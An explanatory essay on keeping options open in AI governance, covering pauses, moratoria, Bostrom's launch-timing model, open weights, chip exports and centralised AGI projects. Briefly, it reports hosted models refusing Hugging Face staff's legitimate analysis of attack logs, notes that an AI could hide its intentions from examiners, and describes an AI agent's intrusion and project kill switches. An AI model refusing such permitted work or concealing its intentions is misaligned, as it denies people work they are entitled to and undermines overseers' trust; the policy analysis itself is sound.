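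*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* points out that the value of the option to change course later depends on the power and motives of the people who inherit it. As an invented example, suppose the future has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. If nobody can change course later, survival is worth 20. If later people could stop all bad futures before they did harm, survival would be worth 60, so the option would add 40. If they were able and willing to stop only a tenth of the bad futures, the option would add 4.

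Free and thoughtful people might still choose badly. One commenter on the essay feared that they might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits, or insist on harsh retribution. The commenter suggested that option value works best for a person who keeps their own options open, because humanity as a whole may want something very different from what that person wants.

This is a strong objection to the claim that avoiding extinction is enough. It is weaker against Bostrom's argument, because he also wants later people to have uncorrupted values and be inclined to use their power wisely. He counts a permanently flawed future, as well as extinction, as an existential catastrophe. But his broader goal is harder to achieve, because preventing a pandemic, for example, would keep people alive without making their rulers any kinder.

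MacAskill adds that extinction might not leave the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives aliens around a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the cosmos. On those figures, the chance that another civilisation would take humanity's place is about three in four. The value of survival then depends largely on whether humans would make better choices than their replacements.

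### Deciding after the danger has passed

Ord and MacAskill have each proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, would work out what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill thinks this would be worth many centuries. A company that built the first aligned AGI might do something similar, using the AGI to end the immediate danger and leaving the larger questions to a process that everyone could join. Waiting is attractive because people would still own slaves if the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, and the present generation probably has serious moral blind spots too.

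However, ending the danger takes power, and those who hold it may not give it back. During an intelligence explosion, leaders would have good reasons to set up mass surveillance, for instance to stop people from making cheap biological weapons. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could cause so much upheaval so quickly that leaders might need far more stable institutions just to live out their natural lifetimes. Once they had built those institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort. The reflection would then take place under arrangements that somebody had already chosen.

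Ordinary growth would also continue during the reflection. Goldstein and Salib observe that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to finish reflecting before any radical change would have to block even modest growth, and perhaps ban AI development and space settlement. They prefer to rely on the reflection that democracies already practise, in which voters can remove a government when things go badly. They argue that this ability to correct mistakes becomes more valuable as lock-in becomes easier, which is persuasive as long as voters can still remove the government.

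Space is the clearest case where the most powerful could decide the outcome by default. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. A few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. MacAskill thinks a star system might be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first group to claim one could keep it indefinitely. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he therefore suggests delaying widespread settlement and restricting claims to resources beyond Earth.

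Goldstein and Salib are less worried about who gets to space first, because trade can move resources to whoever values them most and governments can break up monopolies. They cite Standard Oil, which once dominated the American oil industry and doesn't dominate world markets today. But the US government was strong enough to break it up, and no government could do the same to distant settlers if they could defend themselves against anyone. A government that wanted later generations to decide who owns space would still have to decide, before the first launch, who could go and what they could claim.

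## Whether pausing AI development keeps options open

The most direct way to put off irreversible decisions about AI would be to stop building more powerful systems for a while. People could still build them after a pause, but once they have built them they may be unable to stop, because they have lost control of the systems or because too many people depend on them. On this reasoning, an unnecessary pause would do much less harm than launching a system that proves fatal.

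The argument that pausing AI development keeps options open assumes that people could end a pause when they wanted to and would lose little in the meantime. Its advocates usually want the pause soon, which makes sense only if a later one would be harder to get or do less good.

AI can still cause harm during a pause that everyone obeys. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of running existing ones. During a pause, nobody trains stronger models, but people keep running the existing ones, and each month adds another chance of harm. If developers slow down instead of pausing, they run risky models for longer before reaching the same capabilities. Either kind of delay therefore makes people safer only if safety researchers use the time well.

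### What happened to earlier moratoria

In an essay for *AI Pause Debate 2023*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett sorted past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. He also described a German moratorium that the government first meant to last three months. Some of his cases look different in light of later events.

| Moratorium | Barnett's view | What happened |
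|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms), 1974 | Quickly lifted | Scientists agreed on safety rules in February 1975 and resumed most of the work |
| Gain-of-function research (making germs more dangerous in order to study them), 2014 | Quickly lifted | The US government resumed funding in December 2017, then halted it again for dangerous experiments in May 2025 |
| Genetic screening, 2013 | Quickly lifted | US regulators had told one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports, and allowed a first one back in 2015 |
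| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Became a ban | The Soviet Union and the US resumed testing in 1961, and a 1963 treaty then banned all but underground tests |
| Human cloning and inherited gene editing | Became a ban | Many countries still forbid both |
| German nuclear power, 2011 | Extended | Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 |

The nuclear test moratorium is a poor example of a temporary halt becoming permanent, because it collapsed before the treaty existed. The German case is also weaker than it looks, because the moratorium revived an old decision. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures only a few months before the 2011 accident at Fukushima. Cloning and gene editing support Barnett's worry better. On the other side, the gain-of-function moratorium lasted three years, so it did not end very quickly.

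The recombinant DNA moratorium ended quickly partly because the scientists could specify conditions for resuming their work. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical and biological containment that laboratories could achieve. Barnett doubts that AI developers could do the same. If a government demanded proof that a new system was safe, he thinks developers might fail to provide it for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. But the geneticists never proved that their experiments were safe either. They agreed on precautions that seemed good enough, and a pause on AI could end in the same way if developers were able to meet the standard for lifting it.

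People could also make more money by ending a ban on AI than by ending one on cloning. Barnett himself argues that a long pause would need very strong global coordination, and probably a world government, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Even if an international ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress could bring the price back down.

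Barnett therefore fears both that a pause would last too long and that nobody could sustain it without a police state. These fears are in tension, though a pause could do both kinds of damage if it lasted for decades in the countries that obeyed it while others kept developing AI. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. A commenter replied that people and states would almost certainly end a pause rather than live under totalitarian enforcement.

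How easily a pause ends also depends on who imposed it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects the least trouble when a leading developer pauses alone and uses up some of its lead, because the pause ends when competitors catch up. A government moratorium can last longer. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom also notes that officials might keep postponing the restart even after deciding to go ahead.

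Suppose a successful launch of advanced AI is worth 100 units and a failed one nothing, and a pause would raise the chance of success from 80% to 90%. If a permanent ban is also worth nothing, the pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11%. If people could live reasonably well without advanced AI, so that a permanent ban is worth 50, the limit rises to 25%. People who think humanity would do fine without superintelligence can therefore accept a much higher risk of a pause becoming permanent than people who think missing it would be a disaster.

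### Starting again

Lifting a pause may not return developers to where they were, because chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime. People in this debate call the result an overhang. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples over a one-year pause. If quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research, as in one of Gan's illustrations, the laboratory would resume from the same point at twice the speed. Barnett thinks people who foresaw such a jump might keep extending the pause to avoid it.

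Gan shows how a laboratory could use the extra computing power for safety instead. At full speed, it would spend half its computing power on making models more capable. If it starts a year late, it can follow the same path with better protection, using an eighth of its computing power for capabilities and the rest for safety research or customers. This works only if somebody holds the laboratory to the smaller share. A pause meant to be reversible therefore needs a rule that limits this share after the restart, as well as an end date.

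A joint pause by two rivals may also become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but less than six after two years. So the leader's safety margin against cheating halves even when both sides comply. In the baseline case, the agreement can support a review date no later than about 19 months after it starts.

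In the same model, the two sides might still want to try pausing because the global probability of catastrophe is 80% if they race and about 7% if they both pause for two years. These figures depend on assumed levels of danger, so they don't measure how dangerous a real race would be.

### What people lose by waiting

Bostrom has long argued that humanity should reduce the risk of extinction even if that means long delays. In his 2026 paper he takes up the narrower question of when people alive today should want superintelligence for their own sake. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation. The surgeon may become more skilled, but the patient may die while waiting.

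He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years works out to an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise have.

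When people can wait, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it saves more expected life, by making the launch safer, than it loses through people who die before the launch. Rearranged, Bostrom's formula means that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a success (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk declines, about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. The starting risk is not in the formula and affects only how long people have to wait before the risk is low enough. The delays below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch levels follow from the formula.

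| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because a long delay is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves too little if it is very slow. In the top row, where safety research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice under this method is to launch at once, even with a 50% chance that everyone will die.

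These delays change a great deal if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, someone facing a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year should wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. Discounting removes most of the value of the centuries of extra life but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In one scenario AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, people should pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives. If they could also choose how fast to get there, they should reach AGI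 immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice depends on being able to stop at the right moment. Skipping the five years also means that AGI arrives with a risk of 50% instead of about 39%. The calculation includes that loss but not the other harms a rush could cause, such as worse security, fewer trained safety researchers and a rival close behind.

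### Whose lives, and how long they last

The best delays in the tables depend heavily on the assumption about longevity. Bostrom briefly considers a case where superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. In his timing formula, with a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this assumption lengthens the best delay from eight months to almost 11 years. People who expect superintelligence to bring good medicine but no end to ageing should therefore favour a much longer delay.

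Better medicine without superintelligence would have a similar effect, because fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom tests a case in which AGI already exists, its risk starts at 50%, and death rates fall at once to the level he expects after a successful launch. The best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 if he also halves his usual discount rate. He says even a foreseeable breakthrough against ageing could justify waiting much longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

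In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects most strongly to Bostrom's omission of future generations. Bostrom says he has set them aside for later work, but Häggström thinks he is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. The omission affects the answer because, in Bostrom's calculation, a 20% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a fifth of the population. The survivors in the second case could have children and rebuild, while extinction would prevent any later generations from existing.

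Suppose the only downside of waiting is the chance, say 0.1% a year, that something else destroys humanity first, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. By the same formula, a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year would justify a delay of about 29 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 1%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which considers the interests of humanity as a whole, likewise finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept.

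*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that more than 10²³ possible future lives should outweigh the billions of people whom faster progress might save. More accurate risk estimates can't settle this disagreement, because two people who agree on every risk in Bostrom's table can still want delays that differ by decades if they disagree about whose lives count.

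Häggström also objects that Bostrom replaces what people want with what would maximise their expected years of healthy life. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Consent matters for option value too, because a launch would end everyone's option to wait, including that of people who would have preferred to keep it.

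Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might drive work into secret military projects. It might also come so early that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again, a possibility that is central to the dispute about timing.

### Pausing now or pausing later

People who want to delay a pause argue that a month of safety research will achieve more when AI can do much of the work. Some think a pause at that stage would be ten times as useful as one today. On this view, political support for pausing and a company's lead over its rivals are both scarce, so it would be a waste to use either early. They point out that a pause just after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have achieved almost nothing.

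People who want to pause as soon as possible reply that the later pause may never happen. AI that can replace human workers will be worth a vast amount of money, so companies will lobby harder against stopping. Systems that speed up safety research will also speed up research on more powerful AI, probably by more, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. Inspectors will also find secret projects much harder to detect once one person with a good AI assistant can do work that used to take a team of specialists.

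Developers would be under great pressure to continue, because stopping would certainly lose them money and might lose them their lead, while the disaster is only possible and they can persuade themselves that it is unlikely. However, many people already dislike AI, and if it starts to take their jobs, public opinion may make it easier for governments to stop development than it is now.

The timing of a pause also affects how much danger people live through. Gan's model allows for later research to be more productive, but a late pause can't undo the risk people ran before it began. A regulator that has promised to keep the danger below some level every month has already broken that promise if the danger passes that level before the pause starts. During a later pause, people would also be running more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, AI models.

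The world could pause AI development more than once. An early pause could give governments practice, set a precedent and create the inspections that a later pause would need. Developers could also use it to make AI better at philosophy and long-term strategy. Some advocates fear that otherwise the systems available during a later pause will be good at programming and persuading people but poor at the most important questions.

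Suppose a pause now is worth 1 unit and a pause at human-level AI is worth 10. If there is a 30% chance of getting the later pause, waiting for it is worth 3. Pausing now as well is worth 4 if the early pause doesn't change that chance, and 5 if it raises the chance to 40%. But if people conclude that the early pause was pointless and the chance falls to 15%, pausing now as well is worth only 2.5. With these numbers, the early pause is a mistake only if it lowers the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how a first pause would affect people's willingness to pause again.

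Developers could also slow down instead of stopping, so that researchers could deal with problems as they appeared. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, favours slowing down now and slowing down further later. According to the post, the most important time to pause is when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans entirely obsolete.

### What recent company delays can show

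The recent delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are close to what Bostrom means by a developer using up its own lead. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic put off the early training of its next model by six weeks. Both delays were voluntary, and neither company needed a treaty or a new law to resume.

The delays show that a company can stop briefly to fix a specific problem. They are much weaker evidence that a long pause would be reversible. Both companies earn money by releasing models, so they have a strong reason to resume. A government ministry or an international inspectorate might have no such reason, and its staff might take the blame for an accident without sharing in the benefits of progress.

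Six weeks is also a short time for research. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the danger of a model at a given level of capability. At that rate, six weeks would reduce the danger by a little over a quarter. Anthropic planned to move some of its staff, not all of its computing power, so the scenario would imply a smaller reduction. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan fitted the 2.9-month figure to judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in whose worked example the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes at full speed.

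What a regulator can guarantee depends on how productive safety research is, which is unknown. In the same scenario, the leading developer can finish up to 12 months late without a rival catching up. That gives it at most 30 months in total, and it needs at least 17 of them to make its final model safe enough. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the developer needs more than 34 months, so the regulator can limit either the danger or the delay, but not both.

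### Building the ability to pause

A government that does not want to pause today can still make sure it could pause next year. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, and Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", from September, both call for this preparation. According to Gan, Amodei also argues that slower gains in capability could allow a year or two for testing, alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

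To enforce a pause, inspectors would first have to confirm that no computers were training or improving the models it covered. If the pause allowed safety research, they would also have to distinguish it from work on making models more capable, which often uses the same chips and methods. Companies and governments could develop these checks and practise them while training continued.

The same checks would allow measures short of a complete stop. The AI Futures Project has suggested that developers use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. It also suggested that they do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Officials could adjust either rule by changing a number, which is easier than ending a moratorium.

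It also suggests capping the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1% per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. This would be a weak limit, since a company that stayed at the cap for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing such a catastrophe. It would also be the hardest rule to enforce, because assessors would have to measure the danger, whereas the other rules could be enforced using only records of how companies use their computers and models.

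Preparing for a later pause can be worth more than pausing early. In the example where a later pause is worth 10 units, if inspections and agreed procedures raise the chance of getting it from 30% to 50%, they are worth 2 units. That is twice as much as pausing now, even if nobody stops work today. They would also make an early pause more useful, because people could check whether everyone was complying.

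But the ability to pause carries risks. Inspectors who can stop a dangerous project can also stop a safe one, and Bostrom warns that a strong enforcement system could push the world in a totalitarian direction. It might also make a permanent ban easier to impose. A government that builds such a system to keep its choices open must therefore decide at the start who can order a pause, how long it lasts unless renewed, and who can end it.

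## Open weights, chip exports and centralised development

Letting inspectors stop an AI project gives them an option and takes one away from the developers. Disputes over open weights, chip exports and centralised development involve the same kind of trade-off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never withdraw the model, but this also means that nobody can take it away from its users. A country that sells chips to a rival gives up control of them, but refusing to sell may push the rival to make its own. A single AI project is easier to stop than several competing ones, but also easier to seize. The advice to keep options open can support either side of each dispute, depending on whose options people count and over what period.

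### Staged release

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator. It announced the model in February but held back the largest version because it feared misuse. It then published progressively larger versions, and released the weights of the largest one 264 days after the announcement.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists much shorter delays since then. The weights of Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's own gpt-oss were published on the day each model was announced. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot made Kimi K3 available through its servers, then published the weights 11 days later. Moonshot recommended running it on at least 64 AI chips, so many people who could download the model could not run it.

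Other developers now give access in stages to models they keep on their servers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave access first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI can still reverse every stage of this launch, unlike the last stage of GPT-2's release.

The time a developer gains by withholding weights depends on how soon somebody else publishes a comparable model. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A developer that copied the GPT-2 release schedule today could therefore expect a comparable open model before the schedule was half over. The developer in the worked release example had a year to test its model, but with a four-month lag it would have to finish within four months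 for the result to affect whether the public gets such a model at all.

The lag may differ for a particular danger. For cyber capabilities, Commey reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish. Each developer can argue that its own release changes little because a competitor would soon publish anyway, but that argument fails if the competitors are all relying on it too. If they agreed to hold back, they could gain much more than four months.

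### Patches and pivots

Developers also choose between small changes and large ones. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models this choice using a single number that represents the state of a company's technology and reputation. The number drifts up and down at random, and only the company can see it. The company waits while the number stays between two triggers. If it falls to the lower trigger, the company patches its product, for example with a small adjustment to the model or a price change, which is cheap and easy to reverse. If it rises to the upper trigger, the company pivots, for example by switching to a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

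The company also decides how often to publish results on performance and safety. In the model, its best strategy is to announce a short pause in publishing just before a major release and resume afterwards. Outsiders would then learn least just before the step that is hardest to undo. A regulator could respond by requiring safety results before each new base model. Buhai suggests testing the theory by looking for such pauses in release notes and evaluation reports, but the paper does not establish whether companies behave this way.

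In this model, debt can distort the timing of pivots by a limited amount and hardly affects patches. The limit depends on what the switch would cost someone who took over the company. This measure of reversibility leaves out the public. A company can't recall even a minor patch once it has published it as open weights, but it can switch off an entirely new model that it keeps on its own servers.

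### Whom withholding delays

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. A well-funded attacker might steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign model. Volunteers who maintain free software may be unable to do any of these.

In his model, each group finds substitutes at a constant rate *λ*. After *t* years, publishing the weights has raised the chance that a member of the group has access by *e*^(−*λt*). His illustrative rates give these results after one year:

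| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one anyway | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual attackers with no other route | No substitute | 0% | 100 points |

Here publication helps defenders more than well-funded attackers, but it helps casual attackers most. If defenders found substitutes faster than well-funded attackers did, publication would help those attackers more than defenders. With a substitution rate of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, it adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' access as to the defenders'. Experts can strip safeguards from open weights, but safeguards can still help because many casual attackers won't manage to remove them or won't bother.

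A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This gives them a useful head start only if they finish protecting their systems before the model is published and before attackers find a substitute. In Commey's baseline, defenders take almost five months on average. By his formula, they have about a 70% chance of finishing in time if publication is a year away. If a competitor publishes a comparable model after four months, the chance falls to about 50%. If defenders are slow and attackers are fast, it can be as low as 11% even with a full year.

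Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in 8% of cases with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. He also included a one-off penalty for publishing because nobody can recall published weights, but he had to assume its size. If the penalty is large enough, permanent control is best however quickly attackers find substitutes.

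Open weights have helped defenders in at least one real attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Its staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, so the case doesn't show how often this happens. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model in reserve.

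Governments value the same independence. A US national security memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing systems the agencies rely on for their missions. A state that fears losing access to a foreign company's model, as Fable 5's users did that month, has a similar reason to want weights it can keep. But it may not want a rival state or a criminal to have the same permanent access.

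Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, where access depends on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. Commey's results suggest that the tiers should not depend on capability alone, because the right decision can differ between two equally capable models if attackers can already get a substitute for only one of them.

The dispute depends partly on how long developers withhold weights. A developer that withholds them for a few months can still release them later, and most users lose only a few months of access to them. If developers generally withheld weights for many years, users and smaller states would depend on a few companies. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by measuring how long attackers and defenders each take to find substitutes, how soon defenders turn access into working protection, how many attackers could act only after a public release, and how often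 hosted models block legitimate security work. These measurements would not determine how much importance to give a very unlikely but irreversible disaster.

### Chips that are sold, rented or refused

US controls on chips can slow the training of future open models, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Selling chips is also harder to reverse than renting out computing power. The United States can't take back a chip sold to a Chinese company, though the advantage it gives will fade as better chips appear. If the company rents computing power from a data centre instead, the provider can cut off its access.

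The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading supplier, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is now two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences for such chips by default and began judging each application individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China can't exceed half of those to US customers, and the chips must pass independent tests in the United States and incur a 25% tariff there.

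The US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in six months, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, but far fewer reached China. In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

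The larger gap in the controls was that Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) reports that the controls covered where a chip went but not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to Nvidia chips in Malaysia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if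 their owner starts using them to give Chinese companies that much computing power.

However, the government may not be able to rely on this power. The Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore treats the rule as an apparent expansion of the department's powers. If a court rejected that expansion, access to rented chips would be harder to cut off than it now appears.

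An invented example shows why it matters whether a country sells chips or rents them out. Suppose that denying China advanced computing is worth 2 units a year to the United States for the next five years and 5 units a year after that, when AI matters more. If the US refuses now and China becomes self-sufficient in five years, the US gains 10 units. If the US rents computing to China instead, and this delays self-sufficiency until year eight, it can cut China off after year five and gain 15 units over the next three years. If it sells the chips, China will still have them after the cutoff, which might reduce the gain to 3 units a year, or 9 in total. Refusing now would then be slightly better than selling.

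With these numbers, renting is better than refusing only if it delays self-sufficiency by more than two years. A delay that long may be too much to expect, because Beijing can't safely rely on a supply that Washington can easily cut off. Even the conditions on H200 sales have this problem. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Chinese officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through US territory.

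There is good early evidence that denying Chinese companies computing power hurts them. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an estimate that overseas data centres provide about 30% of their AI computing power. Before the new rule, a US think tank expected this supply to grow from the equivalent of one million H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Tencent has warned that a future generation of its AI model could take longer to develop, and Alibaba may scale back its long-term plans for new data centres. China's top chipmaker, SMIC, is already running at 98% of capacity, and some buyers face waits of more than a year. However, the rule is only weeks old, and companies' warnings are not measurements of its effect.

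The evidence that denying China chips speeds up its own production is harder to interpret. Huawei said its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But it announced this in September, before the new rule and while the US was approving H200 sales. Earlier restrictions may have led Huawei to speed up, or China may have wanted its own chips regardless of US policy.

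American officials had hoped that limited sales of Nvidia's H200 would slow China's move to its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Beijing's refusal to let in 600,000 H200s is evidence against this. But Chinese technology companies wanted the chips, so sales might have prolonged their dependence on American suppliers if Beijing had allowed them. Beijing may have refused because years of restrictions had convinced it not to depend on those suppliers. If so, sales might have worked in 2022 but came too late.

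Once China has more factories and engineers who can make advanced chips, resuming American sales won't make them disappear. A US official who cares mostly about the next two years has a strong case for denying China chips, but one who wants leverage in the 2030s has more reason to worry that denial will speed up Chinese production. Malaysia and Singapore lose options too, because their data centres may have to turn away large customers that they could have lawfully served a month earlier. To settle the American dispute, researchers would need to know whether Chinese companies order fewer domestic chips when both governments let them buy foreign ones. They could also compare the growth of Chinese chip production with companies' plans from before each round of controls.

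### One project or several

If a government put all advanced AI development into one project, it would have only one project to stop. If five competing developers each had an independent 90% chance of stopping at a serious warning, all five would stop only about 59% of the time, compared with 90% for an equally cautious single project. But anyone who seized the single project would face no rival developers, and might then be able to make their power last.

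Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how to make a US government project safer, without endorsing one. The government would probably start it to reach AGI before its adversaries. She therefore advises its leaders to "maintain optionality", meaning that they should stay able to abandon a fast race if they find that they can't win it safely. She proposes seven features:

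- reports to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability, with protected channels for staff who disagree
- pause protocols that both technical staff and leaders can trigger, and checkpoints where the team must make the case that continuing is safe
- a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or block major steps
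- internal auditors, and a team that estimates risks without also being responsible for managing them
- a geopolitics division that tracks rivals and plans for crises, including stolen weights and an internal power grab
- research on how to verify international limits on AI
- a plan for using AI in research, with limits on what the systems may do

A warning would have to quickly reach someone with the power to stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would require a pause.

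Most of these features would make the project easier to stop. They would offer less protection against a president who wanted to misuse it, because the project would belong to the executive branch. The board's legal powers would help only if Congress and the courts were willing to enforce its decisions.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes spreading control of AGI development across several democracies. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important for making chips. Members would need the project's permission to train any model above a set amount of computation. Forethought hopes this near-monopoly would let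 the project slow down at dangerous moments, since even a few months' pause could be very valuable.

To stop any one country from taking over, Forethought proposes putting half of the computing power outside the US and dividing the encrypted weights among the founding members. The leaders of each founding member would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought accepts that the US might reject these switches. Each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own, but then a worried member could withdraw its contribution but couldn't stop the others.

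The voting rules would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two thirds. The other founding members would have 15%, so with their support the US would just reach that threshold. Forethought's summary also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, but its draft treaty omits this condition. Without it, the US might be able to take major decisions alone, because companies could buy shares that carry no votes. If they bought all 23% of the shares set aside for later investors, and the project counted only the remaining shares, the US would have about 67.5% of the vote.

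The first treaty would be temporary. Members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. This fits Forethought's aim of avoiding permanent decisions where possible. Intelsat's members replaced their interim agreements with permanent ones in 1973, but satellites had not given any of them the power to dominate the rest.

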